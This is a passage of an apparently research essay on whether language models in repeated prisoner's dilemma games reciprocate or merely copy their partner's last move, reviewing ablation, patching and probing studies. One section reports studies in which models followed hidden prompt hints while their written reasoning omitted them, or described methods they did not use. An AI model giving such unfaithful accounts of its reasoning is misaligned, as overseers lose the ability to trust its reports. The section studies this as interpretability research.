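| Always defect | 91% → 96% | 66% → 6% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 68% → 13% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

The table leaves out grim trigger because the best reply to it changes during the game, so the published probability of the best move can't be converted into a probability of cooperating.

If the starting values had come from copying the partner, cooperation should have been much more likely against the program that always cooperates than against the one that always defects, but the difference was only 7 percentage points. The model mostly defected against both programs, so its own moves were similar in the two sets of records. Those moves would also have favoured "Defect" if the model had a strong tendency to repeat itself.

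Inference about the opponent does not explain the model's behavior any better. Before reasoning, the model correctly identified the always-defect program 91 percent of the time, but still gave cooperation a probability of 66 percent. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap between beliefs and actions in models that answered directly. Those models would have received higher payoffs in about 95 percent of games if they had played the best reply to the beliefs decoded from their activations.

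A general preference for cooperating explains the starting values best. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every history length from 0 to 80, even though at length 0 there was nothing to copy. In the game study, the preference might also come from the wording of the probe question, since a fixed bias towards one answer would produce the same pattern.

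These averages could still hide some partner copying. The games against random play are a good test of this because the partner's moves don't depend on the model's. If the starting probability of cooperating is higher after the partner's last move was "Cooperate" than after "Defect", that move is affecting the answer. Tirapongprasert and colleagues do not report this comparison, and they did not test any attention heads.

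### How reasoning led away from tit-for-tat

Reasoning made defection more likely against every opponent in the table, which was an improvement against three of them but a mistake against tit-for-tat. In nearly half the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model ended with the wrong belief about its opponent, and in 94.6 percent of those rounds it had held the right belief earlier.

In one such round, the model's belief in tit-for-tat was close to certain from about the fiftieth to the sixty-seventh sentence. The model then returned to one of its own earlier defections in the record. Eight sentences later it had abandoned the correct belief, and defection was becoming more likely.

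The 94.6 percent figure is less striking than it looks. The model already named tit-for-tat in 49 percent of these rounds before reasoning, and repeating the probe after every sentence gave the right answer many chances to appear briefly.

The errors grew more common as defections accumulated. The average probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 55 percent in the first ten rounds to 73 percent in the last ten, and the model more often identified its opponent as one that always defects. This could be a reasonable inference from limited evidence, because if both players have defected for ten rounds, the ten-round window looks the same whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect.

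Copying would produce the same trend, because "Defect" appears more and more often in both the record and the model's restatements of it. Repetition in the reasoning could also make a wrong belief harder to abandon. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that reasoning models, including Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, often get stuck repeating the same text, especially at low temperatures.

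The games against the program that always cooperates are evidence against copying. In one of them, both players cooperated for seven rounds, then the model defected in the eighth and in every remaining round. Before the eighth round, its record contained 14 moves, all "Cooperate", so partner copying, own-move persistence and context-matched copying all predicted cooperation. Own-move persistence could have helped sustain the later defections, but it can't explain the first one.

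### Removing sentences and reading the inner layers

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested which sentences affect later ones. They deleted sentence i and measured how much the model's predictions for the words of a later sentence j changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Nearby sentences naturally affect each other more, so they divided by the average for pairs the same distance apart in that round:

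link(i, j) = KL(i → j) / average KL at distance j − i.

They counted two sentences as causally linked if this ratio was at least 8. In most rounds, the model reviewed the record, settled on a hypothesis about the opponent and calculated payoffs. Against the two programs that never change their move, it spent about 31 percent of its sentences identifying the strategy. Against less predictable opponents, that share was about half as large. Late in those games, the model spent half of its sentences reciting the record or reconsidering earlier steps.

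A strong link between two sentences in a model's reasoning may result from copying. If the model writes "In round 3 I defected" twice, deleting the first instance makes the second harder to predict, because an induction head has less to copy. To test for this, experimenters could paraphrase the first instance instead of deleting it. The link depended on meaning if the second instance stays as easy to predict, and on wording if the paraphrase disrupts prediction as much as deletion does.

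To look for ideas missing from the written reasoning, the team used a Jacobian lens. The ordinary logit lens ignores the way later layers would transform an inner layer's contents. The Jacobian lens estimates that transformation with a matrix for each layer ℓ,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for positions t′ at or after t,

where h is the residual stream. Multiplying an inner activation by this matrix and converting the result into logits gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to promote.

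In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" and related words appeared in the lens 605 tokens before the model wrote any of them. In 74 percent of rounds, such words appeared in the lens but never in the reasoning. When the team divided each round's reasoning into segments, these words appeared in the lens in 23 percent of segments against the program that always cooperates and 14 percent against the one that always defects.

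Token copying doesn't require a concept of exploitation, so these readings suggest that the model represents how the moves affect the players. They don't show that the concept influences the choice, and the team leaves removing such concepts to future work. Attention heads can also be tested in this model. Bogdan and colleagues found heads that concentrate on a few important sentences, and switching them off reduced math accuracy more than switching off random heads did.

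### Arguing from written reasons

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, argue that models' written reasons show strategic play. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with classic strategies and older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model received the rules, up to 20 past moves and the chance that the match would end after each round. It then wrote a short rationale and a one-letter move. The tournaments produced 31,949 of these moves.

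The best evidence against copying comes from varying the chance that a match ends after each round. When that chance rose from 10 to 75 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 85 to 2 percent, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 88 to 96 percent. At 75 percent, matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so most moves were opening moves, with no earlier move to copy.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also describe "strategic fingerprints", with Gemini ruthless and OpenAI's models trusting. However, when the game had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini both had a reciprocity contrast of 0.54 and persistence contrasts of 0.36 to 0.37. GPT-4o-mini was more willing to cooperate after rounds in which the two players' moves differed, but that difference largely cancels out in both contrasts. Models from the same company can also differ in style. In *Large language models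 converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 newer models, cooperation rates among Google's models ranged from 8 to 57 percent.

Two language models coded a tenth of the rationales for whether the player modelled its opponent. One coder counted only explicit hypotheses about the opponent's strategy and found modelling in 73 percent of these rationales. The other found it in 86 percent because it also counted sentences such as "Since my opponent cooperated last round, I will cooperate now," which a model that only copied its partner's move could also write.

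After an opponent's defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76 percent of the time when they modelled the opponent in their rationale and never when they didn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such patterns as evidence that the reasoning shapes the move. But there were only about 23 cases without modelling, and the influence could run the other way, since a model already inclined to retaliate would naturally mention what its opponent did.

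Payne and Alloui-Cros's most interesting evidence is a mistake by an OpenAI model, which wrote that both players had consistently cooperated although its opponent had defected in the previous round. The model then cooperated. They argue that a model deciding from the actual record would more likely have defected. The case suggests that the move depended on the written reasoning. But cooperation at such a point was not rare, since GPT-4o-mini cooperated after 16 to 47 percent of the rounds in which it alone had cooperated, depending on the tournament. In this case, the model could also have copied its move from the false sentence, which mentioned cooperation.

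### Whether the stated reasons are the operative ones

A model can give a plausible reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint, such as "the answer is C", into a prompt. The models usually adopted the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Barez, Wu and colleagues note that such tests can overstate the problem.

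Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation: each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the steps must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. A partner's last move could act like a hint, pushing the model towards the same word while its written reasoning discusses only trust and future payoffs. That explanation would fail the third condition because it leaves out the partner's move.

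Models also describe textbook methods they did not use. In an example from the review, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying digits, but its activations showed that it had partly relied on something like a lookup table. A model that has read about tit-for-tat could explain its mirroring just as fluently, whatever caused it.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research suggesting that a model's stated reasons are more reliable when it needs to write them to get the answer. This supports the belief results in the game study, where reasoning raised correct identification of the program that always cooperates from 2 to 88 percent. But no model needs written reasoning to repeat its partner's last word, so its stated reasons could easily leave out the influence of copying.

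Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two paths from prompt to answer, one direct and one through the reasoning. When a hint changed the answer, the 14-billion-parameter model from the game study acknowledged the hint in 54.3 percent of cases, compared with 89.4 percent for Qwen3-8B. The team then looked for measures that didn't depend on reading the text but would rank the two models in the same order. A gradient-based measure of the share of the answer's sensitivity that fell on the prompt gave the same ranking. A measure based on blocking the answer's attention to the reasoning ranked them in the reverse order.

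A similar test for games would keep the written reasoning fixed and change only the partner's last move in the record. Suppose the mirroring effect is 4 logits when the model writes new reasoning for each record and 0.4 when the reasoning stays the same. About a tenth of the effect would then not depend on changes in the words of the reasoning. Some of that tenth could travel through the activations at those words, which change with the record even when the words don't. Blocking the answer's attention to the prompt would remove only the direct path from the record to the answer.

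Fixed reasoning will sometimes contradict the altered record, and the contradiction could itself change how the model plays. Experimenters can reduce this problem by using reasoning that doesn't mention the last round.

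## What mechanistic evidence can and cannot show

No one seems to have published an experiment that switches off the copying heads in a language model that clearly mirrors its partner. Several possible results of such an experiment would sound decisive but be compatible with both copying and reciprocity.

### When removing the heads ends mirroring

If mirroring disappears when researchers switch off a model's induction heads, but not when they switch off random heads, then the model needed its induction heads to mirror. It may have needed them to copy the partner's word, or only to read the record of past moves, which a reciprocating model must also do.

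Reading a game record seems to depend on induction heads. When Bajaj and colleagues had the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reproduce lists, it moved from one item to the correct next item with a probability of 0.90 with 50 random heads turned off, but 0.28 with 50 induction heads turned off. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that removing induction heads often disrupted models' retrieval of a single target episode from their context, while removing random heads usually did less harm. A game record is also a series of similar episodes, and a model has to pick out the last one to respond to it.

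A reciprocating model may also need induction heads to look up the payoffs. If the options are called L and R, the model can interpret its partner's L only by finding L in the rules and reading what follows it, such as "you get 0 points". Induction heads do this kind of lookup, so switching them off could stop a model from working out how its partner's move affected its score.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks claims about a component from weak to strong:

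1. Its activity correlates with the behaviour.
2. Its activity contains the relevant information.
3. Removing it changes the behaviour.
4. It matters specifically for this behaviour.
5. It plays a known part in the mechanism.

An ablation with good controls supports the third claim. Huang tried to establish the fourth using GPT-2 Small. The model was given four words, then the first three again, and had to predict the missing one. Switching off one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But the five heads also affected an unrelated arithmetic task. In a larger rerun, their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by only 0.06, and random heads often showed a difference at least that large.

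Three of these five heads were in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which depend on an earlier layer. A head can therefore be important for copying even if it doesn't find and copy the word itself.

Ablation code must also remove the output of the head being tested. Huang audited an existing program that zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the model had mixed the heads' outputs. The effects it measured had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

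### An invented example

In an invented example, the partner's last move changes a model's logit difference by 2.0. This mirroring effect falls to 0.4 when the induction heads are turned off, and to 1.9 when the same number of random heads are turned off. Induction heads therefore seem to account for 80 percent of the mirroring. But turning them off also reduces how often the model answers correctly when asked what its partner did last, from 98 percent to 55 percent.

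Random guessing between the two possible answers is right 50 percent of the time. If the model guesses at random whenever it cannot identify the partner's move, it identified the move in 96 percent of cases before the ablation and 10 percent afterwards. A model that reciprocated when it identified the move and otherwise acted independently of it would have an average mirroring effect of roughly 2.0 × 10 / 96 = 0.2 after the ablation. The actual effect is 0.4, so the ablation removed no more mirroring than we would expect from a reciprocating model that could no longer read the record, and the result does not show copying.

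If recall stayed at 98 percent, the model could still find its partner's last move, so failing to read the record would no longer explain the loss of mirroring. Copying would be the better explanation, but it would not yet be established, because the removed heads might have carried something like "my partner took advantage of me" to the answer position while other heads handled the recall question.

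A score of 98 percent can also hide damage. GPT-2 Small got 99.5 percent of Huang's copying prompts right, and a model that accurate can lose a lot of confidence without changing its answers. Experimenters should therefore also record the logits of the recall answers. They should also ask the ablated model how many points it got in the last round, and which move by its partner would have earned it more.

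A player can answer questions about the rules correctly without understanding them. Economists see this problem in human players of public goods games, who choose how much to pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, cite a study in which participants had to pass a quiz on the incentives before playing. Afterwards, 74 percent got another comprehension question wrong.

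### When mirroring survives

If mirroring continues without the induction heads, other heads may have taken over their role. Gong and colleagues studied such backup heads most closely in GPT-2 Small, but their method for finding them also beat random selection in all eight other models they tried, which came from six architecture families.

Models can also copy ordinary words using either token heads or the concept heads that copy meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports that Llama 2 7B could no longer copy nonsense when its token heads were ablated, but it could still copy lists of English words. It could also copy these lists when the concept heads were ablated instead. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences that it would normally have repeated word for word.

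Ablating token heads in a game with the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" could leave copying largely intact, because concept heads could still copy the meanings of the words. Nonsense labels would be better, since they have little meaning to copy. The contrast between token heads and concept heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, so experimenters should first check that removing the token heads stops the model from copying the nonsense labels.

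Experimenters can also disable induction without listing every head and its backups. Wang found that deleting a two-dimensional part of the residual stream destroyed 82 to 96 percent of the induction capability of six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a model's mirroring effect stayed near 2.0 after such a deletion, copying of exact tokens could hardly be the main cause. Reciprocity or copying of meaning could still explain it. If the effect disappeared, the experimenters would again need to check whether the model could still read the record.

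Strong attention to the partner's last move would do even less to distinguish copying from reciprocity, because both require information about that move. Strong attention also doesn't establish that a head has a large effect. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes a transformer for tables of data in which two first-layer heads had equally concentrated attention. Removing one had a large effect, but removing the other had almost none.

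### Changing words, payoffs and past moves

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By this standard, the copying hypothesis should predict a model's moves when researchers change the action words, the payoffs and the agent's own past moves one at a time.

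Let E be the change in the agent's logit difference when the partner's last word changes from the one that originally meant defect to the one that originally meant cooperate. If the different influences simply add up,

E = kW + hH + rP.

Here k is the strength of partner copying, h that of context-matched copying and r that of reciprocity. The experimenter sets the other three values:

- W is 1 if the players share their action words and 0 if they use different ones.
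- H is 1 if the agent's past moves matched its partner's previous moves and −1 if they were the opposite.
- P is 1 with the original payoffs and −1 if the payoffs of the partner's two options have changed places, so that the word that used to help the agent now hurts it.

Suppose that the invented model has k = 1.2, h = 0.4 and r = 0.4.

| Change to the prompt | Predicted effect E |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
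| Separate action words | 0.8 |
| Partner's payoffs exchanged | 1.2 |
| Agent's past moves reversed | 1.2 |
| All three changes | −0.8 |

Experimenters could estimate the three strengths from the first four rows. Separate words lower E by k, while each of the other two changes lowers it by twice the corresponding strength. As a first check, the three estimates should add up to 2.0. The last row is a real prediction because the estimates don't use it.

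The formula also implies that if the induction heads produce both kinds of copying, and ablating them leaves recall at 98 percent, the remaining effect of 0.4 should be reciprocity. Swapping the partner's payoffs should then change it to −0.4. If it stays at 0.4, the remaining effect is not reciprocity, and some form of copying has probably survived.

The influences may not be additive. Swapping the payoffs changes what every past round meant, which may change the model's estimate of its partner. The points shown in the prompt must also match the new payoffs, or the prompt will contradict itself. If the predictions fail for such reasons, the copying account is at best incomplete.

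Published experiments have made only some of these changes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), like Han and colleagues, only multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Lorè and colleagues always labelled the moves A and B and listed A first, and they describe the effect of the labels as an open question.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos varied more of the prompt. They kept the payoffs and the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" but presented the prisoner's dilemma as a neutral task. With Llama 3 8B always giving its most probable answer, this change raised cooperation from 2 percent of rounds to all of them, so its earlier defection evidently did not follow from the payoffs alone. They also replaced each payoff x with 2x + 1, which again preserves the incentives. These tests measured the overall level of cooperation, so they don't show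 how much of the partner effect depended on the words.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) is a close precedent for using patching to separate the partner's word from its payoff meaning. It separated a token from the role it plays in a pattern, in Llama 3 70B. The model saw two examples of a pattern such as ABA or ABB, made of random tokens, and completed a third with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers compared prompts in which the same token played different roles with prompts in which the pattern stayed the same but the tokens changed places. Heads in the early and middle layers carried the role, and later heads retrieved the token that filled it.

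Experiments on games also need both kinds of comparison. If the effect depends on the word, patching between prompts with the same word but exchanged payoffs should make little difference. Patching between prompts with different words but the same payoff meaning should make little difference if the effect depends on that meaning.

Where the patch is applied matters because the late heads in Llama 3 70B retrieved a token even though it had been selected by an abstract rule. A model that cooperates because of the payoffs would also have to retrieve the word for cooperating, so patching its late heads could look like evidence of copying. Patching at the partner's last move, or in the layers where information about that move first reaches the answer position, would be more informative.

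### Whether copying can be a form of reciprocity

Suppose these tests show that a copying circuit produces a model's mirroring. Researchers could still disagree about whether the model reciprocates.

A model that mirrors its partner by copying might still be competent at reciprocity. Any system that follows tit-for-tat must retrieve the partner's last move and match it, and attention heads are well suited to that. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's competence because it solves a problem differently from people. They argue that competence depends on how general and flexible the computation is. By this standard, a model with a general method for addition is competent even if the method is strange, while a model that has memorised a huge table of sums is not, because it would fail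 on new sums.

The heads that Yang and colleagues found strengthen this case. They continue a pattern of roles instead of words, so similar heads might lead a model to cooperate after its partner does, even when the two players use different words for cooperation.

An agent that only copies its partner would also pass common behavioural tests of reciprocity. *SODE* (2026) measures direct reciprocity partly by how much less often an agent cooperates after its partner has exploited it than after mutual cooperation. An agent that only repeated its partner's last word would get the highest possible score on this part of the measure.

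The opposing argument is that reciprocity responds to an action's effects. Bardsley and Sausgruber, in *Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society*, use this to distinguish reciprocity from conformity in people. Someone who conforms would pay into a pot that benefits nobody if enough others did, but someone who reciprocates would not, because they gained nothing from the others' payments.

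One experiment put people in groups of six. Each player had 10 tokens to keep or put into the group's pot, and each token in the pot gave every member half a token. Some players also saw what another group had contributed, and this influenced their own contributions even though it could not affect their earnings. So people conform as well as reciprocate, and the two can look the same when players see only their own group's behaviour.

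In a similar test for language models, experimenters would tell the agent the last move of a bystander, a player in a separate game whose choices don't affect the agent. They could also change the payoffs so that the partner's move no longer affects the agent's points, which makes P zero in the formula. A model that copies should keep mirroring in both tests, while one that reciprocates should stop unless it has another reason to match the move.

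Millière and Rathkopf's standard of generality leads to much the same test. A circuit that keeps matching the partner's word after the payoffs stop rewarding it is not a general method of reciprocating. Copying can implement reciprocity only if something in the model turns the copying on and off according to the payoffs.

Researchers could test whether payoff information controls the copying heads by saving the activations at the payoff table in a game where the partner's moves matter and inserting them into a game where those moves don't matter. If the heads then start copying the partner's word into the answer, payoff information controls them. Finding payoff information somewhere in the model would not show this, because, as Millière and Rathkopf note, researchers can decode features that contribute little to what a network does.

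Some disagreement would remain about habits acquired in training. A model might mirror its partner because mirroring earned rewards during training, even though the payoffs in the current prompt have no effect on the mirroring. Those rewards would then explain why the circuit exists, but not the current move, so this counts as copying under the definition used here.

A model that fails the payoff tests may still be able to reciprocate under other conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of understanding other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the question. A model can also fail because one mechanism interferes with another. Millière and Rathkopf describe small transformers that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but still made errors because memorised answers interfered. Strong copying could mask a response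 to payoffs in the same way. If so, switching off the copying heads should make the model's choices more sensitive to the payoffs.

### Results against hypotheses

Each hypothesis in the table is taken to be the whole explanation of a model's mirroring. "Copying" in the first column means the general ability to repeat random tokens.

| Result | Partner copying | Context-matched copying | Reciprocity |
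|---|---|---|---|
| Removing induction heads ends mirroring and recall | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Removing them ends mirroring, with recall and payoff answers intact | Fits | Fits | Unlikely, unless the heads carried payoff meaning |
| Mirroring and copying both survive | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Mirroring survives, but copying is almost gone | Unlikely, unless the model copies meaning | Unlikely, unless the model matches meaning | Fits |
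| High attention to the partner's last move | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Effect vanishes with separate action words | Predicted | Counts against | Counts against, if the model understood the words |
| Effect reverses when the partner's payoffs are exchanged | Counts against | Counts against | Predicted |
| Effect reverses when the agent's past moves are reversed | Counts against | Predicted | Counts against |
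| Patching shows the partner's word promoting itself, whatever it means | Predicted | Counts against | Counts against |

### From open models to frontier models

Outsiders can run all of these tests only on open-weight models, and results can differ even between closely related models. Huang ran the same tests on GPT-2 Small and a smaller relative, DistilGPT2. In DistilGPT2, the most important heads clearly mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, but in GPT-2 Small the larger run did not support that conclusion.

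Model size can also matter. Llama 3 8B, the only model that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ablated and steered, played almost the opposite way from the 70-billion-parameter version when both answered in one word. We therefore can't assume that an explanation of the smaller model's moves applies to the larger one, let alone to a frontier model from another company.

Yang and colleagues showed that causal experiments are possible at 70 billion parameters, but their task had no payoffs or partner. The same experiment on a game would be a better guide to frontier models than another ablation of GPT-2 Small. It would still not account for differences in training, which can change how much models of the same size copy.

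Outsiders studying a closed model can change the words, payoffs and past moves in the prompt, but they can't switch off heads or patch activations. They often see only the chosen move, so they have to estimate logit differences from repeated trials, which works poorly when the model nearly always makes the same choice. If it is a reasoning model, they usually can't hold its written reasoning fixed either.

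Researchers could use open models to check how far to trust these behavioural tests. They could use prompts to estimate the strength of copying in, say, 20 open models of different sizes and families, then check whether ablation gives similar estimates. If the two estimates agreed across the whole range, the prompt test would be reasonable evidence about copying in a closed model. If they disagreed, or agreed only in small models, the test would provide little evidence about a closed model's circuits.

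Behaviour alone can still rule out some explanations. For example, Pal and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 show that a fixed tendency to repeat the partner's word cannot be the whole explanation, whatever circuits these models contain.
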